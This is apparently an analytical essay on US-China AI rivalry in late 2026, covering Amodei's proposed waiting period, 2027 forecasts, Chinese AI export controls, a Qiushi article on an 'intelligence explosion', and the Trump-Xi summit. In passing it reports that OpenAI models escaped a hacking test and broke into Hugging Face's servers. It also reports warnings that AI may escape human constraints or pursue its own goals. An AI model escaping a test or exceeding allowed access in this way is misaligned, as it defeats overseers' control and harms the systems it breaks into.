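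In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei gave a more detailed plan for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

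A 90-day wait is about half of the six-month lead Sullivan described. In practice it would shorten the lead by less than 90 days, because the company could keep working by other means, but the loss would recur with each much stronger model. Amodei evidently thought America could accept that loss.

Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had already postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its model weights better, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost". Companies that expected a Chinese rival to overtake them within weeks would probably not have done this. But Anthropic's delay was also partly a way to protect its lead, because a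 rival that stole the weights would have the model at once.

### Forecasts of a threshold in 2027

Some Americans outside the government came to expect a sudden change very soon. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published an update to its timelines. All the forecasters in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

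The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is much weaker evidence than directly observing AI replace researchers, and people who study AI risk for a living may be quicker than others to expect that replacement. But the project expects AI to reach, within about a year, the "single, profound threshold" that Mazarr said would upset his own forecast.

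Reaching such a threshold first would matter because it could widen a company's lead. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI doubles the speed of its research once it crosses the threshold. By the time the Chinese company crosses six months later, the American company has done what would previously have taken a year, so the distance between their models has doubled. If each new model speeds up research further, the distance grows even faster.

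Americans who believe both this forecast and Sullivan's estimate can expect the United States to reach that point first. The forecast should therefore worry Chinese leaders more than American ones, if they accept it.

### China drafts controls on its own AI

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the proposal, as described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely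 exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The draft suggests that Chinese officials thought their companies had technology worth keeping from foreigners, whereas in 2017 the State Council was planning how to catch up. The order in the spring to undo Meta's purchase of Manus had shown similar confidence, but it applied to one company, while the new list would cover much of the industry.

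Chinese officials may also have wanted something to bargain with. China used its rare earth controls to obtain a truce in 2025, and it published this draft a month before Xi was due to meet Trump. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. This gave the ministry some immediate influence over the industry before it had to decide how strict the final rules would be.

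The exemptions for open-weight models preserve most of the strategy that Di Dongsheng had praised. But developers still need a simplified licence, which the government could use to delay or refuse the release of a future Kimi K3. Officials would have an obvious reason to do so if a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Mythos.

The controls would not give Chinese developers any more chips, so they would do little to help a government that expected defeat within months. They make more sense if the government expects to be selling and guarding AI for years.

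### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

*Qiushi* is the Party's theoretical journal, and officials read it for guidance on the approved line. On 16 November it published an article signed Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

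According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Sceptics replied that it could be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. They could also question the translation, since some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence rather than a runaway process in which AI improves itself.

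Earlier Chinese publications support Sheehan to some extent. When China Daily printed Zeng Yi's warnings about superintelligence in February, it added that the views were not necessarily its own. In July a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website discussed how OpenAI's models had escaped a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's servers, but it mostly reported other people's opinions about losing control of AI, including those of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown. Qing stated the danger directly, in the printed journal, and did not present it as a foreign scientist's opinion. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November, so its editors evidently still stood by it.

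The rest of Qing's article supports the sceptics. The warning takes up one sentence, and much of the article is about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the exclusion of poorer countries from AI. Qing wanted governments to draw safety "red lines" but leave companies room to experiment, and did not ask anyone to slow down. The article ends by comparing AI to a powerful horse that people should learn to ride.

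Qing was also describing a danger to everyone, and did not write that America might use an intelligence explosion to dominate China. Qing complained that "individual countries" keep imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and that this has destroyed the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. The article doesn't mention the American mathematical results, although it appeared almost six weeks after OpenAI released hundreds of them.

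The two fears are related, however. If AI can suddenly become far more capable, it matters whose laboratory this happens in, even if nobody loses control of the AI. Party officials who take Qing's sentence seriously may be drawing that conclusion in private, and they would be unlikely to admit it in a public article calling for international cooperation.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found other signs of concern. They argue that China reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay mostly because of the way he wrote about the Communist Party. Chinese officials had not commented when Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies made similar calls for a slower pace in June and July. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that Chinese technology and policy specialists were sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it, and that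 some influential ones had privately shown interest.

The private conversations are useful evidence because the participants had little to gain from flattering an American proposal there. But Sheehan and Zhuang don't identify the participants, and specialists who talk to American researchers are likely to be more worried about shared risks than those who don't. Sheehan is also the source of the stronger reading of *Qiushi*, so both findings depend partly on one person's judgement.

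### Chinese laboratories and self-improving AI

Chinese developers had been discussing AI self-improvement for months before *Qiushi* did. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which said Mythos was getting closer to improving itself. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published the report *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It sets out five stages through which AI might come to improve itself without human help, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

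By November company leaders were saying similar things. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang Jie of Zhipu described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warned that it would make human oversight harder. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

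These statements weaken the claim that only Americans think this way, but they don't show that Chinese companies can build AI that improves itself. That requires many experiments, and the companies lack the chips to run them. Zhipu is also publicly listed, which gives it a reason to try to impress shareholders.

Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI to do most human work without expecting it to give one country permanent control. That would explain how Yao could treat self-improvement as ordinary engineering a few months after calling the race a "long-term game". But there are clear exceptions, such as Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who has a roadmap to superintelligence. In August, two commentators wrote in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026) that leading companies and research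 institutions were shifting their attention from AGI to superintelligence, but that many obstacles remained.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi describes the US-China relationship as generally stable and positive, and as a "giant ship" that both countries should keep steering in the right direction.

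Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This was three days after *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival, but Xi's public position had hardly changed from the one he gave in Washington in September.

Trump told the summit that America opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". An agreement between two leaders would suit him better than global rules, because he could decide what it meant and no international body could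 enforce it.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said it was unrelated to competition between the two countries.

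Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so the only public evidence for it is the word of an American official who wanted the trip to look successful. If he was right, the agreement went further than the pledge Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has said what counts as a "major" action, or whether a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved".

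*Qiushi*'s article makes Bessent's account somewhat more believable. Qing had warned that AI was giving commanders less time to decide, and that an algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict very quickly. Chinese officials who shared that concern would have had reason to agree with Trump. But Qing recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because the great powers trusted each other too little for anything harder. An unwritten understanding may have been the most that either side would accept.

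The two governments had agreed on the dialogue and incident channel in September. The Shenzhen meeting added only a promise of guardrails and Bessent's account of a conversation. Even a firm agreement on military decisions would, like the channel, do more to prevent accidents than to ease fears of deliberate action by a rival.

### "Development is paramount"

On 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays, several of China's best-known AI advisers spoke at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide the pace of development, not a few chief executives. Faisal's account of the forum relies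 on a South China Morning Post report.

Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design or change their own goals, which he would restrict. These are similar to the systems that worry Amodei, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already having to deal with self-improving AI. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of innovation. Regulators don't let a new airliner carry passengers until it has passed their tests, so his comparison also partly resembles Amodei's plan.

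It is hard to know in practice when Gao's exception applies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies making the best models might not know in advance when one would exceed the limits they had set. If so, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems would come too late for the first one. Amodei's waiting period is meant to address this problem, and none of the Chinese speakers is reported to have offered another solution.

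Gao advises the government but does not make its policy, and the two American essays, published only days earlier, gave him an obvious occasion to defend Chinese development. His remarks still fit what the government was doing. They also suggest that he did not expect an American victory in 2027, because if he had, he would have had reason to welcome any American delay.

### Whether time seems shorter than in February

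American specialists clearly thought they had less time than in February. In September RAND, where Mazarr works, published a strategy for what it called an "uncertain path to superintelligence". Clark (2026) summarises its advice in *Import AI 473* as spending money immediately to keep America's options open, including by finding out what AI systems at home and abroad can do, developing ways to verify agreements, and preparing emergency plans. Mazarr had recommended some of this, but he expected gradual progress, while the new strategy is designed for a future in which nobody knows what to expect. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which may be why he highlighted the strategy.

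American officials changed less. Trump took the risks of AI more seriously in November than in September. Sullivan, who is out of office, said he did not believe the world would "get through this period" without American and Chinese diplomacy. He also called avoiding a "race to the bottom" on safety perhaps the most important race of all. Both men were talking about what AI might do, and neither suggested that China was about to overtake America.

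In China, the change is clearest in the Party's own journals. In June Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal, that AI was a tool and not a form of life, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang admitted that China still depended on foreigners for advanced training chips and was often in the awkward position of a "catcher-up", but he thought the competition was moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China was strong. Five months later Qing was warning of machines with their own goals. The two writers had different subjects, so the contrast may exaggerate the change, but *Qiushi* had at least made it respectable for officials to talk about a sudden leap in AI.

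That does not mean China's leaders expected one soon. Qing gave no date, Xi repeated his September wording, and the AI Plus targets are still set for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Di's case for patience also assumed that China had about five years to fix its chip shortage. If China's leaders believed the AI Futures Project's forecast, they would have to abandon that timetable and concentrate their chips and money on one or two enormous training projects. Nothing Chinese officials published between October and early December called for that.
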